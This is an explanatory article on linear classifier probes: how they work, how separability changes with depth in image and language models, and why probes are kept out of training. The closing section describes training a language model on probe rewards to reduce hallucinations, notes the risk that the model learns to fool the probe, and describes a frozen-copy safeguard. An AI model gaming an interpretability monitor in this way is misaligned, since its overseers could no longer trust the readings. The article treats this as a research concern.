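# Alain and Bengio's linear classifier probes: the 2016 paper, its findings and its later use

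## The question behind the paper and how a probe works

A linear classifier probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the output of one layer of a neural network without changing the network. Its score measures how well a linear rule can tell classes apart using that layer's output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for networks that classify images. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Researchers have since used probes on language models to look for many other properties.

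A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. An image enters as a list of pixel values. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the results. A common one is the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, or features. Training adjusts the weights in these sums.

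The last layer of a classification network is a linear classifier. It scores each class by a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then picks the class with the highest score. This is a weak kind of classifier. With two features and two classes, each example is a point on a plane, and a linear classifier can only divide the plane with a straight line. If some line puts every point on the correct side, the classes are linearly separable. Alain and Bengio use the term more loosely, as a matter of degree. The better the best linear classifier does on a layer's activations, the more linearly separable the classes are at that layer.

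The last layer of the network is a linear classifier, so the classes need to be close to linearly separable by the time they reach it. Training directly encourages separability there, while any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. Alain and Bengio wanted to know how much of it there is at each layer.

### A worked example: XOR

For example, a and b could be two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, a function called exclusive or (XOR).

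| a | b | a × b | label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four cases form the corners of a square, with the two 1s diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line can separate the 1s from the 0s. The best line classifies three corners correctly, which gives a prediction error (the share of examples a classifier gets wrong) of 25%.

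A probe, however, is trained to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. The loss is the average, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. A classifier that always gives each of two classes a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit, which is chance level here.

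No linear classifier on a and b beats that. Write its score as z = w₁a + w₂b + c, where a high z means a high probability for label 1. The scores at the two corners with label 0 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores at the two corners with label 1. A good classifier would need the first sum to be low and the second to be high. Because they are equal, any shift from a fifty-fifty answer toward the right label at some corners is matched by an equal shift toward the wrong label at others. Cross-entropy rises more from the wrong shifts than it falls from the right ones, so the best classifier sets both weights to zero and gives each label a probability of one half.

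If the classifier also receives the product a × b as a feature, a weighted sum can compute the label, which equals a + b − 2ab in all four rows of the table. The score 10(a + b − 2ab) − 5 is +5 when the label is 1 and −5 when it is 0, which gives a cross-entropy of about 0.01 bits. Doubling the weights and the constant term brings the loss below 0.0001 bits, and scaling them up further brings it as close to 0 as you like, though never exactly to 0.

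The classifier has no new information about the label, since anyone who has the two bits, a and b, can multiply them. An ordinary layer can also multiply them, because the product of two bits equals ReLU(a + b − 1), which is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU.

A layer can even discard information and still make the labels easier for a linear classifier to predict. Suppose a layer passes on only the sum a + b and the product ab. The inputs 01 and 10 now produce the same two numbers, so the layer carries 1.5 bits about the input, where the raw bits carried 2. A linear classifier on these two numbers still gets every label right.

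### Less information, better classification

This is the puzzle that Alain and Bengio started from, on a bigger scale. Information theory has a quantity called mutual information, written I(X;Y), for how much one variable reveals about another. A theorem called the data processing inequality limits what computation can do to it. If Z depends on X only through Y, so that the variables form a chain X → Y → Z, then

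I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

A network is such a chain, in which the label goes with an image, the first layer computes its activations from the image, and each later layer computes its own from those of the layer before. So no layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it, or than the raw pixels. Yet linear classifiers do better on the deeper layers, as the results in the next section show. This raises the question of what improves with depth.

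Alain and Bengio illustrate their answer with two versions of a lion picture: a hex dump of the image file, with its bytes printed as digits and letters, and the image as people would normally see it. According to the caption, the hex dump contains more information, but only the image is useful to someone who has to decide quickly whether to run. The answer to "lion or no lion?" is at most one bit, and both versions contain it, but it takes much more work to extract from the hex dump. Alain and Bengio conclude that the role of a neural network is to produce computationally useful representations, and that information content in the technical sense is the wrong thing to track.

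I think most readers will find that convincing, but it is a moral drawn from a picture, with no quantity attached to "useful".

 Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied the missing quantity four years later.

Their definition starts from a set V of predictors that an observer is allowed to use, for instance all linear classifiers. The members of V must be able to ignore their input, which a linear classifier does by setting its weights to zero. Then take two losses:

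- H_V(Y), the lowest expected cross-entropy that any member of V can reach in predicting Y without any input;
- H_V(Y | X), the lowest that any member of V can reach when it gets X as input.

The usable information that X holds about Y is the drop from one to the other:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V, it can behave very differently. In the XOR example, suppose V is the set of linear classifiers. The lowest loss is 1 bit both without input and with the raw bits, so the usable information is 0. Adding the product lowers the loss to 0 and raises the usable information to 1 bit. Ordinary mutual information is 1 bit with or without the product.

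Computation can therefore create usable information, which does not obey the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the message's subject, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader with realistic computing power can learn almost nothing from the encrypted version until someone decrypts it. They make the same point about images. No function of the pixels can have more mutual information with the label than the pixels have, but good features let a simple predictor do better than it would on the pixels, and representation learning aims to produce such features.

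There is no contradiction, because the theorem limits what a classifier of unlimited power could extract from a layer, and a linear classifier is far more limited. A probe estimates how much information about the label a linear classifier can use at a given layer.

### Training and reading a probe

The basic procedure takes a finished network and freezes it, which means holding all its weights fixed. One picks the layers to measure and runs labelled examples through the network. For each example, layer k produces a list of activations, h_k. The probe for that layer is the function

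f_k(h_k) = softmax(W h_k + b).

Here W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. Together they turn the activations into one score per class. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Training adjusts only W and b, to minimise the cross-entropy against the correct labels. Each layer gets its own probe, with its own W and b. The researcher then tests each probe, preferably on examples it was not trained on, and orders the results by layer depth.

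Alain and Bengio consider the loss on validation data (examples held back from training) more meaningful than the training loss, though they acknowledge that it is hard to track in some set-ups. In many of their experiments they report the prediction error instead of the cross-entropy, because it is often what people ultimately care about. The two measures can give different results. On XOR, for example, a line can classify three of the four corners correctly, even though the lowest cross-entropy a linear classifier can reach is no better than chance.

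Large networks need an extra step to keep the probes small. The early layers of Inception v3, an image classifier that Alain and Bengio studied, have a few million activations each. A probe needs 1,000 weights for every activation, one for each class in ImageNet, the photo collection used to train the network. A single probe then takes up several gigabytes, more than the entire network. For Inception v3, Alain and Bengio used a fixed random subset of the activations. For another network, ResNet-50, they pooled each channel (a grid of activations from one filter) over its height and width, leaving one number per channel. They also mention learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but call it "probably a worse idea than it sounds" because the projection can take more storage than the probe. Using fewer activations also makes overfitting less likely. With enough activations, a probe could fit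 even random labels on its training examples, which would make its result meaningless.

Freezing the network also saves time. The same image always produces the same activations, so one can compute them once, save them to disk and train the probes from the saved copy. With ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 examples a second by running the network, and about 6,000 a second by reading from disk. ImageNet's usual training set has about 1.28 million images. At those speeds, running the network on the whole set ten times would take about a day and a half, while saving the activations once and reading them back ten times would take a little over four hours.

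Probes can also run while the network is still training, as long as they don't affect its training. Networks train by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate how a change in each weight would change the loss. Without a safeguard, the probe's loss would also flow back into the layers below and push them towards better separability. The probe would then be an auxiliary classifier, helping to train the network it was meant to measure. TensorFlow, the software library Alain and Bengio used, has a function called stop_gradient that passes the activations to the probe unchanged but stops the probe's loss from flowing back into the network. Keeping the probe's weights separate from the network's during the updates also works. Their diagrams mark the connection with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that lets current through in only one direction.

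Alain and Bengio use a linear classifier because its loss is convex. For fixed activations, the cross-entropy of a linear classifier with a softmax is roughly bowl-shaped as a function of its weights, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The lowest loss therefore depends only on the activations and the labels, and two people who train long enough will get the same reading whatever weights they start from. Without convexity, a bad score at layer 5 could mean either that the layer has poor features or that the probe trained badly. In practice, training stops near the minimum, and Alain and Bengio tell researchers not to worry much about the remaining distance if the readings are useful to them.

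People repeatedly suggested using probes with several layers. Alain and Bengio called the idea premature, because such a probe loses convexity and is itself a small neural network, so one could start putting probes inside the probe. The work of Xu and colleagues points to a second problem. Allowing more predictors can lower the best achievable loss but never raise it, and as the set grows towards all possible predictors, usable information turns back into mutual information, which cannot rise with depth. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the product of the XOR bits itself, so the raw bits would look like perfectly good features. A sufficiently powerful probe therefore no longer measures what the network's layers have done. This doesn't prove that a linear probe has exactly the right amount of power, but it has the same power as the network's own last layer, so it is a natural choice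 for this question.

### Where the idea came from

Alain first used probes as a side tool in a project he never published. His doctoral thesis, *Auto-Encoders, Distributed Training and Information Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), describes an attempt to train a network of about two thousand layers at a time when ordinary backpropagation from the last layer had no realistic chance of training anything so deep. He planned to build a series of increasingly complex models, each supported by a simpler one. He expected the complex models to make little progress until the models supporting them had reached a reasonable state, after which progress would spread along the series. To track this, he wanted the prediction accuracy of every internal layer as well as that of each model's final layer, so he attached classifiers to the internal layers. Other researchers later presented a very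 similar architecture. Alain states of the probe paper that "This work was all done by me", apart from the usual discussions with others.

In 2010, six years before Alain and Bengio's paper, Montavon, Braun and Müller analysed the layers of three small networks that recognise handwritten digits, in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*. They computed each layer's activations for 10,000 digits they had set aside, then applied kernel principal component analysis, which describes the data by how similar the examples are to one another and ranks the main directions of variation. They fitted a linear model to the leading d directions and recorded its error. In the trained networks, deeper layers gave lower errors with fewer directions. They also ran the analysis on untrained networks and proposed using it for "debugging", since a deep network can perform reasonably well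 even when its first layers do something wrong.

Other researchers were also training plain linear classifiers on hidden layers. According to a review that NIPS, a machine learning conference, posted for one of its 2016 papers, researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of every layer of three well-known image networks to tell animals from non-animals. They then compared the classifiers' decisions with those of people who had to judge the same kind of image quickly, and intermediate layers matched the human decisions best. In language research, several groups in 2015 and 2016 trained simple classifiers on the vectors that represent words or sentences to find out which linguistic properties the vectors encode. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, for example, did this for sentences in 2016.

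Researchers had already fitted classifiers to hidden layers and compared layers by how well a simple model did on them. Alain and Bengio turned this practice into a general method of measurement. They dropped the kernel step and read the activations with the same kind of classifier that the network uses at its output. They proposed placing these classifiers throughout networks, including large ones trained on ImageNet, and checking their results both during and after training. They allowed the classifiers to have their own trainable parameters as long as they never influenced the network.

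Alain and Bengio posted the paper in October 2016 and submitted it to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where it appeared in the workshop track. In its call for papers, ICLR had said that this track would favour "highly innovative, but possibly not fully validated, submissions". ICLR's *Workshop Poster Sessions* (2017) lists it as poster W13 on the afternoon of Monday, April 24. Alain recalls submitting the work in many forms over about two years and having it accepted at workshops twice. By the time of his thesis, colleagues at Google Brain had published a related tool, which he called more general and insightful than his own, though more complex and resource-intensive.

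The version matters when citing the 2016 paper, because its best-known finding, that linear separability rises steadily with depth, appeared about two years after the method. Neither that claim nor the ResNet-50 experiment is in the second posted version or the ICLR submission. Among the posted versions, both first appear in the last revision, from November 2018, a month after the date on Alain's thesis, which already contains them.

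## How classification error changes with depth

Alain and Bengio measured how classification error changes with depth in three trained image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. They also put probes on untrained networks, where random layers made the classes easier to separate in one experiment and harder in another.

### Small networks and random layers

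MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Alain and Bengio took an example MNIST network from TensorFlow's public code. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and two fully connected layers, the second of which is the final classifier. They put probes before and after every convolution, ReLU and pooling step, and measured the probes' error on test images.

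Before training, when the network's weights were still random, the test error already fell from 8% to 2% through the layers. The first ReLU caused the largest drop. After ten passes through the training data, the error improved at every layer but one. It rose slightly at the weighted sums of the first fully connected layer, before their ReLU.

That exception isn't surprising, because a linear classifier on weighted sums of some numbers is also a linear classifier on the numbers themselves, so weighted sums alone can't make classes more linearly separable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, where their measure of separability doesn't change under any weighted sums plus constants that keep different inputs distinct. The nonlinear function that follows can separate more examples or undo earlier separations.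 At a step without such a function, a probe's best possible training loss can only stay the same or get worse, though its test error may move a little either way.

In another experiment, Alain and Bengio used data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Each example was a list of 128 random numbers, and its label depended on which side of a random flat boundary it fell. They passed the examples through an untrained network of 32 layers with 128 units each, and repeated this with 100 datasets. The average probe error rose from essentially zero on the raw data towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing, in the deeper layers.

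These layers destroy no information, at least in exact arithmetic. The network's leaky ReLU halves negative numbers instead of setting them to zero, so doubling them undoes it. A random square weight matrix is also invertible with probability one. In principle, then, someone who knew the weights could recover the original input from layer 32 and read off the label. The mutual information with the label stays at its full value, but the information that a linear classifier can use drops to almost nothing, the reverse of what happens in the XOR example.

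Random layers could not improve the results here, as they did with the digits, because a flat boundary already separated the classes in the random data. Every leaky ReLU bent that boundary. The layers were also no wider than the input, so they added no extra dimensions in which a linear classifier could make up for the bending, and the damage built up over 32 layers. The digits had room for improvement, with an 8% error at the start, and went through only a few layers. The first convolution also turns one grid of pixels into many, and the ReLU makes nonlinear features out of them. Some of these will happen to be useful, as the product of the two bits was for XOR. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, prove that a larger network makes such an increase in separability more likely.

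Alain and Bengio thought the second experiment could also help explain why very deep networks are hard to train. If the last layer's activations are almost useless at the start, the training signal that backpropagation computes from them is almost useless too. They called this "garbage forwardprop, garbage backprop".

### ResNet-50 and Inception v3

ResNet-50 consists mainly of 16 blocks, each a small group of layers whose output the network adds to the block's input. Alain and Bengio trained one probe on the input to an already trained ResNet-50 and one on the output of each block. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so random guessing gives an error of 0.999. The validation error was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth. It rose from one probe to the next only once, from 0.76 to 0.77.

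Some of the fall in error, however, could come from the set-up of the probes. Pooling left one number per channel, so the probes had 256 inputs after the first blocks and 2,048 after the last ones. A probe with more inputs has more weights to fit the data. Pooling also discards the position of a feature in the image, which probably raises the error more for the early blocks because their grids are larger.

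In ResNet-50, the error falls with depth even among blocks of equal width, which also have grids of equal size. The network has three blocks with 256 channels, four with 512, six with 1,024 and three with 2,048, and the error falls within each group. It rises only once, where the width doubles from 512 to 1,024, so the probe with more inputs did slightly worse there.

Alain and Bengio used 17 probes on Inception v3. Of the 17 places they probed, 11 had more than 200,000 features, and a full probe on 200,000 features would take up nearly 1 GB, so they gave each probe a random 1,000 features instead. After the network had trained for two weeks, later layers had lower probe error than earlier ones, almost without exception.

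This result is weaker evidence than the one from ResNet-50. Each probe took only 1,000 inputs, so a layer with 4,000 features kept a quarter of them, while a layer with 426,320 kept about 0.2%. Alain and Bengio acknowledge that this gave some layers an unfair advantage and that they had no simple way to make it fair. The version they submitted to ICLR also labels the errors as training errors. The probes probably overfitted little, because a probe with 1,000 inputs can't memorise much of a training set of 1.28 million images. But Inception v3 was itself trained on those images, so its later layers may separate them better than they would separate new ones, which would exaggerate the improvement with depth.

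In an appendix to the ICLR submission, Alain and Bengio tested the use of random feature subsets on synthetic data. They gave each example 100,000 independent random features. They scored each of 1,000 classes with a randomly weighted sum of all the features and used the class with the highest score as the label. A linear classifier given only 1,000 of the features reached an error of 4%.

This can't be the error on new examples, which should be around 99.7%. The 1,000 features account for only 1% of the variance of each class score. The classifier has no information about the rest, so the correlation between the visible part of a score and the whole score is √0.01, or 0.1. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed scores typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so its visible part lies, on average, only about 0.32 of its own standard deviations above its average. The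 classifier picks that class only if the visible part of its score is higher than those of the other 999, which happens for roughly 0.3% of new examples, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The 4% was almost certainly a training error, because a linear classifier with 1,000 features can fit any labels on about 1,000 typical examples. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which Alain and Bengio do not report. If it is right, the synthetic test gives no reason to trust random subsets. Random subsets may still work better in Inception v3 than in the test, because real features are far from independent. Neighbouring positions in a channel depend on overlapping patches of the image, so a few activations can substitute for many others.

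### Are the layers greedy?

Alain observed that each layer tends to produce better features for linear classification than the one before, even though the training loss directly encourages separability only at the last layer. He called this behavior "greedy" and contrasted it with the hypothesis that a network might "invest" some layers in a rich representation that improves linear classification only at the last layer.

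A steady fall in error is evidence against an extreme version of that hypothesis, in which the error stays flat for many layers and then drops sharply at the end. It doesn't rule out a milder version, in which each layer lowers the error a little but most of what it computes is preparation for later layers.

A better test compares ordinary training with training that really is greedy. In layer-wise training, each layer has its own auxiliary classifier and is trained to make the classes separable immediately, regardless of later layers. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) reports that networks trained with the simplest auxiliary classifiers gained separability fastest in the early layers, then levelled off at a lower value. Networks trained with deeper auxiliary classifiers, which let a layer leave more of the separation for later, gained it more slowly at first but reached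 a higher value.

*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) uses linear probes to compare layer-wise training with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Separability jumped in the early layers and then stopped improving with layer-wise training, while it rose gradually with ordinary training. Both methods ended with perfect separation of the training images, but ordinary training did better on test images.

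Ordinary training thus leaves the classes less separable at the early layers than they could be, apparently in exchange for a better last layer. "Greedy" is accurate only if it means that each layer improves on the one before, because the layers don't improve as much as they could.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) reports a similar result for ResNet-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, on 300 ImageNet classes. Linear probe accuracy rose almost in a straight line with depth, but images of the same class clustered together only in the last few layers. Among each image's 30 nearest neighbours in the activations, the share from the same class was only about 20% at layer 145, then rose to 50% at layer 148, 70% at layer 151 and 83% at layer 153.

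### Where the rise in separability holds

Later work mostly confirms that separability grows with depth in image classifiers, for the labels they were trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that layers nearer the output were more separable in several kinds of network, including ResNets and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that separability improved steadily with depth on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images, using a measure that compares the spread within classes with the distance between them. On MNIST, this measure improved for tens of layers even in networks trained without labels, so a classification loss on the last layer can't explain the improvement there.

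But the improvement often stops well before the last layer. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on every layer of several networks and recorded the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. Some of their results are below. CIFAR-100 has the same number of training images as CIFAR-10, but 100 classes instead of ten.

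| Network | Number of layers | Dataset | Layer that reaches 95% of final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

Masarczyk and colleagues call the remaining layers the tunnel. Making a fully connected network deeper only lengthened the tunnel, while training on more classes shortened it. ResNet-50 may have shown no plateau because it had 1,000 classes to separate. Doimo's results fit this explanation. In ResNet-152, the probes for 300 classes reached their best accuracy only at the end of the network, but probes that told animals from objects levelled off around layer 124. In a vision transformer, the 300-class probes levelled off around block 18 and the animal-or-object probes around block 11.

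The layers in the tunnel still affect the network's performance. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset these layers to their weights from before training, the network performed much worse. In VGG-19, the examples of each class drew closer together in the tunnel and the class centres moved apart, although probe accuracy hardly changed. A probe's error depends only on which side of a boundary each example falls, so it may not reflect such changes.

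This also helps reconcile the tunnel with a law that seems to contradict it. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, shrank by a roughly constant factor at each layer. If the factor were 0.8, ten layers would reduce the ratio to about 11% of its starting value. The ratio can keep shrinking for many layers after the probes have stopped improving. The paper partly explains the law theoretically for networks without nonlinear functions. According to *spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, however, the amount of noise in training and the strength of the nonlinearity determine whether all layers contribute equally or whether the shallow or deep ones do more.

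In some architectures, probe accuracy does not keep rising with depth. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) studies networks made of logic gates instead of weighted sums. When the wiring between layers was random, probe accuracy stopped improving after the early layers and then gradually fell, even in trained networks. In a design that carries earlier results forward and gives every layer access to the original input, accuracy rose steadily with depth on both datasets.

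How probe error changes with depth depends on the labels as well as the network. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes to recognise ten classes from CIFAR-100. In most cases, accuracy was highest just before the later layers they call the tunnel, and fell within them. Those layers had discarded distinctions that weren't needed to separate the original ten classes.

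In language models too, Alain and Bengio's pattern holds for the training target but not for most other properties. The target is the next token, a word or piece of a word. *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (He, 2024) reports that, in many open models, prediction of the next token improves by roughly the same factor at every layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sentiment and political perspective are easiest to read from the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes for properties such as truthfulness and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers of three models on a range of text tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average.

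Skean and colleagues suggest that the middle layers have discarded low-level noise without yet compressing away too much information. Lee and colleagues still consider it an open problem why linear representations in particular are clearest in those layers. Existing theory explains why training should favour linear structure in the last layer, which makes the clearer linear representations in the middle layers harder to understand.

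Even within one network, the best layer can differ between closely related labels. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. Probes for the digits that could still go in a given cell were perfect at layers 4 to 6 but got worse at the last layer. Probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a digit also became perfect in the middle layers, but stayed accurate through the last layer.

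## Why the probes were kept out of training

Probes can be compared with thermometers because Alain and Bengio required that a probe never influence the network. A thermometer is useful because it hardly changes the temperature of whatever it touches. If it gave off heat, its reading would partly reflect that heat.

### The one-way connection

Two update rules make the condition exact. Let θ stand for the network's weights and L for its loss, and let φ_k and ℓ_k be the weights and the loss of the probe at layer k. At each training step, with step size η,

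θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

φ_k ← φ_k − η ∂ℓ_k/∂φ_k.

The probe's loss changes only the probe's weights. Without the stop-gradient, the first rule would become

θ ← θ − η ∂(L + λ Σ ℓ_k)/∂θ,

where λ sets how much the classifiers on the middle layers count. For a probe, λ is zero. With any positive λ, it is an auxiliary classifier. A low error at layer 5 could then mean that the network separates the classes early by itself, or that the classifier at layer 5 made it do so.

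The diode symbol marks this one-way connection, and Alain and Bengio suggest using it in any network diagram where something blocks the gradient.

A probe's result also applies to only one training step, because the best probe changes whenever the network's parameters θ do. Anyone monitoring a network during training must therefore keep refitting the probes. Because the probe's loss is convex, each refit can start from the old weights, though Alain and Bengio note a risk of overfitting.

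### A network that left half its layers unused

Alain and Bengio's main example of a diagnosis uses a network they built to fail. It has 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each and classifies MNIST digits, a task that needs only a few layers. In their experiments, training started to break down at a depth of about 64 layers.

Alain and Bengio then added a skip connection that gave layer 64 the raw pixels as well as the output of layer 63. They expected the second half of the network to learn first, as if it were a 64-layer network, and hoped that training would later bring the first half into use.

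With the skip connection, ordinary gradient descent could train the network. Alain and Bengio put a probe at every layer. Before training, the probes' error rose with depth, fell at layer 64, where the raw pixels came in again, and then rose once more. Training improved the second half, but layers 1 to 63 stayed useless however long it went on. Although their weights weren't zero, no useful signal passed through them. Alain and Bengio call these layers a "dead segment".

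A researcher couldn't detect this from the loss, which depends only on the network's final output. Someone who watched only the loss would have seen an untrainable network become trainable and concluded that the skip connection had worked.

However, high probe error doesn't prove that a layer is unused. Alain and Bengio warn about this in the version submitted to ICLR and give the example of a network that splits into two branches. A probe on one branch has an error of 0.75, a probe on the other has 0.60, and a probe on both together has 0.45. A joint probe can always ignore a branch by giving it zero weights, so the drop from 0.60 to 0.45 suggests the weaker branch contributes something the stronger one lacks. They add that even a branch that is useless to a linear classifier may matter later in the network. In the XOR example, two branches carrying one bit each would be useless to a linear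 probe, even together, until a later layer multiplied the bits.

The network's architecture strengthens the probe evidence that its first half is a dead segment. Layer 64 receives the input pixels directly, and layer 63's output is computed from those same pixels, so the first half can't supply any extra information. It could only help by doing some useful computation in advance, and the probes showed no sign of any. Replacing layer 63's output with a constant and checking whether the loss changes would settle the question. Such tests can overturn a conclusion drawn from probes, as they did for the layers that Masarczyk and colleagues call the tunnel.

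### Letting the classifiers train the network

The first version of the paper and the ICLR submission also describe another way to get the 128-layer network to train. Alain and Bengio put a linear classifier at every 16th layer and added its loss to the network's own. They write that these classifiers "are not probes", and they fitted actual probes at every layer to observe the effect.

With the extra classifiers, the previously untrainable network trained. Layer 1's only training signal had previously had to come back through the whole network, but now no layer was more than 15 layers below a classifier. The probes showed that, for most of the training, the error fell at one layer before it fell at the next, from the input to the output. The final error was unimpressive, but Alain and Bengio had not designed the network for accuracy.

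This experiment also shows how much the one-way connection mattered in the skip-connection experiment. That network had a linear classifier at every layer too. If those classifiers had sent their gradients back, they would probably have trained layers 1 to 63 and fixed the fault, so the readings would not have shown it.

Alain and Bengio modelled the extra classifiers on those in Inception, a family of image networks from Google. The first of these networks, introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), had two small convolutional classifiers attached to its middle layers, and their losses were added to the total with a weight of 0.3. These classifiers were meant to make the lower layers more discriminative, strengthen the gradient there and make the network less prone to overfitting.

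A year later, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) cast doubt on the second of these reasons. Networks with and without an auxiliary classifier trained almost identically until both reached high accuracy, and the one with the classifier pulled slightly ahead only near the end of training. Removing the lower of the two original classifiers did not harm the final network. The paper concludes that auxiliary classifiers act mainly as regularisers.

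Alain and Bengio wanted to use probes to study the auxiliary classifier in Inception v3. For the first version of their paper, they trained the network for two to three weeks and saved a copy every hour, then realised that they could not train about 20 probes for every copy, or roughly 6,700 to 10,000 in total. The final version reports probe results from only four points in training. The auxiliary branch had a slightly lower error than the main one. Alain and Bengio describe it as "leading training", but add that the gap was small and might not last until the end.

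Such a lead doesn't show that the auxiliary branch helped the main one. Testing that requires training the network without the branch. The 2015 comparison did this and found almost no difference early in training, when Alain and Bengio would expect the branch to lead. Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network shows that auxiliary classifiers can make a network train when it otherwise wouldn't, but Inception v3 could already train without them.

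### Training on the classifiers alone

*Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* goes further and doesn't use the loss at the end of the network until the last step. It trains and freezes one layer at a time, so no gradient passes from a later layer to an earlier one.

With linear auxiliary classifiers, an eight-layer network built this way had the correct ImageNet class among its top five predictions for 79.7% of validation images, compared with 79.1% for AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular. Deeper auxiliary classifiers did better. When VGG-11, a standard 11-layer network, was trained with them, it reached 67.6% accuracy counting only the top prediction, compared with 67.9% under ordinary training.

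In such a network, steady improvement from layer to layer is to be expected. As long as the grid of activations keeps its size, a new layer can copy its input and reuse the previous classifier, which gives the same training loss. Training that starts from there and keeps its best result can only match or lower that loss. By contrast, nothing in ResNet-50's training procedure guaranteed the falling error that Alain and Bengio found across its layers.

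The separability comparison described in the previous section still needed an independent measurement, so the researchers fitted new linear classifiers to the layers after training instead of relying on the classifiers used to train those layers. The new classifiers were probes in Alain and Bengio's sense.

### Probe readings as a training signal

Alain and Bengio considered breaking their own rule by using training to discourage certain layers from being useful to a linear classifier. They wondered whether this would handicap the network or whether it would simply adjust, and noted that these would no longer be "non-invasive probes". By 2026, researchers were using probe readings to train language models, mostly to encourage a property rather than suppress it.

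In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that scored well. A probe can be used in this process without supplying the reward. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026), a linear probe on the model's activations predicts the reward, and training uses the prediction to judge whether an output did better or worse than expected. Raising the prediction does not earn the model a higher reward. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with their target values. Probes with hidden layers, with up to nine in some cases, all had a lower correlation. The linear probe also took less compute to refit, which is necessary because the model changes at each training step.

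In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probe scores as the reward itself. They wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is expensive, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample this way and trained probes to predict the results from the activations of a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B-IT. These probes are not linear classifiers but small attention networks, which can give different weights to different words in a passage.

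One pair of probes finds factual claims in the model's answer and estimates how likely each is to be false. The model is then shown a doubtful claim and chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct it. Another pair of probes scores the retractions and corrections. The original model reads the text and rates it for legibility and for staying on topic, and the reward is the probe score multiplied by both ratings.

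People worry that such methods may teach a model to raise a reading without improving what the reading measured, and *goodfire and training on interpretability* extends this worry to any interpretability technique under optimisation pressure.

As their main safeguard, Prasad and colleagues read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model while it processes the text that the trained model wrote. The trained model can't raise its reward by rearranging its own activations, because the probes don't read them during training. Training can still favor wording that scores well on the frozen copy's activations without being correct. The ratings for legibility and relevance rule out some of this wording, but not a fluent and relevant correction that is wrong.

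The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, according to Gemini. The trained model made fewer false claims, which accounted for 10 percentage points, and retractions and corrections that resolved a false claim accounted for 13. The other 35 came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Much of the gain didn't depend on training against the probes, since the original model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. The full system also generated 32 candidate corrections for each doubtful claim and used the probes to choose among them.

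The 10-point change is the clearest evidence that the training itself worked. The trained model made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so the change didn't come from saying less. Gemini, with web search, judged the claims independently of the probes' scores, so the model can't have got this result just by exploiting the probes' errors. But Gemini also supplied the probes' training labels, so any systematic mistakes in its judgements could affect both the reward and the evaluation. The researchers checked samples by hand to limit this risk.

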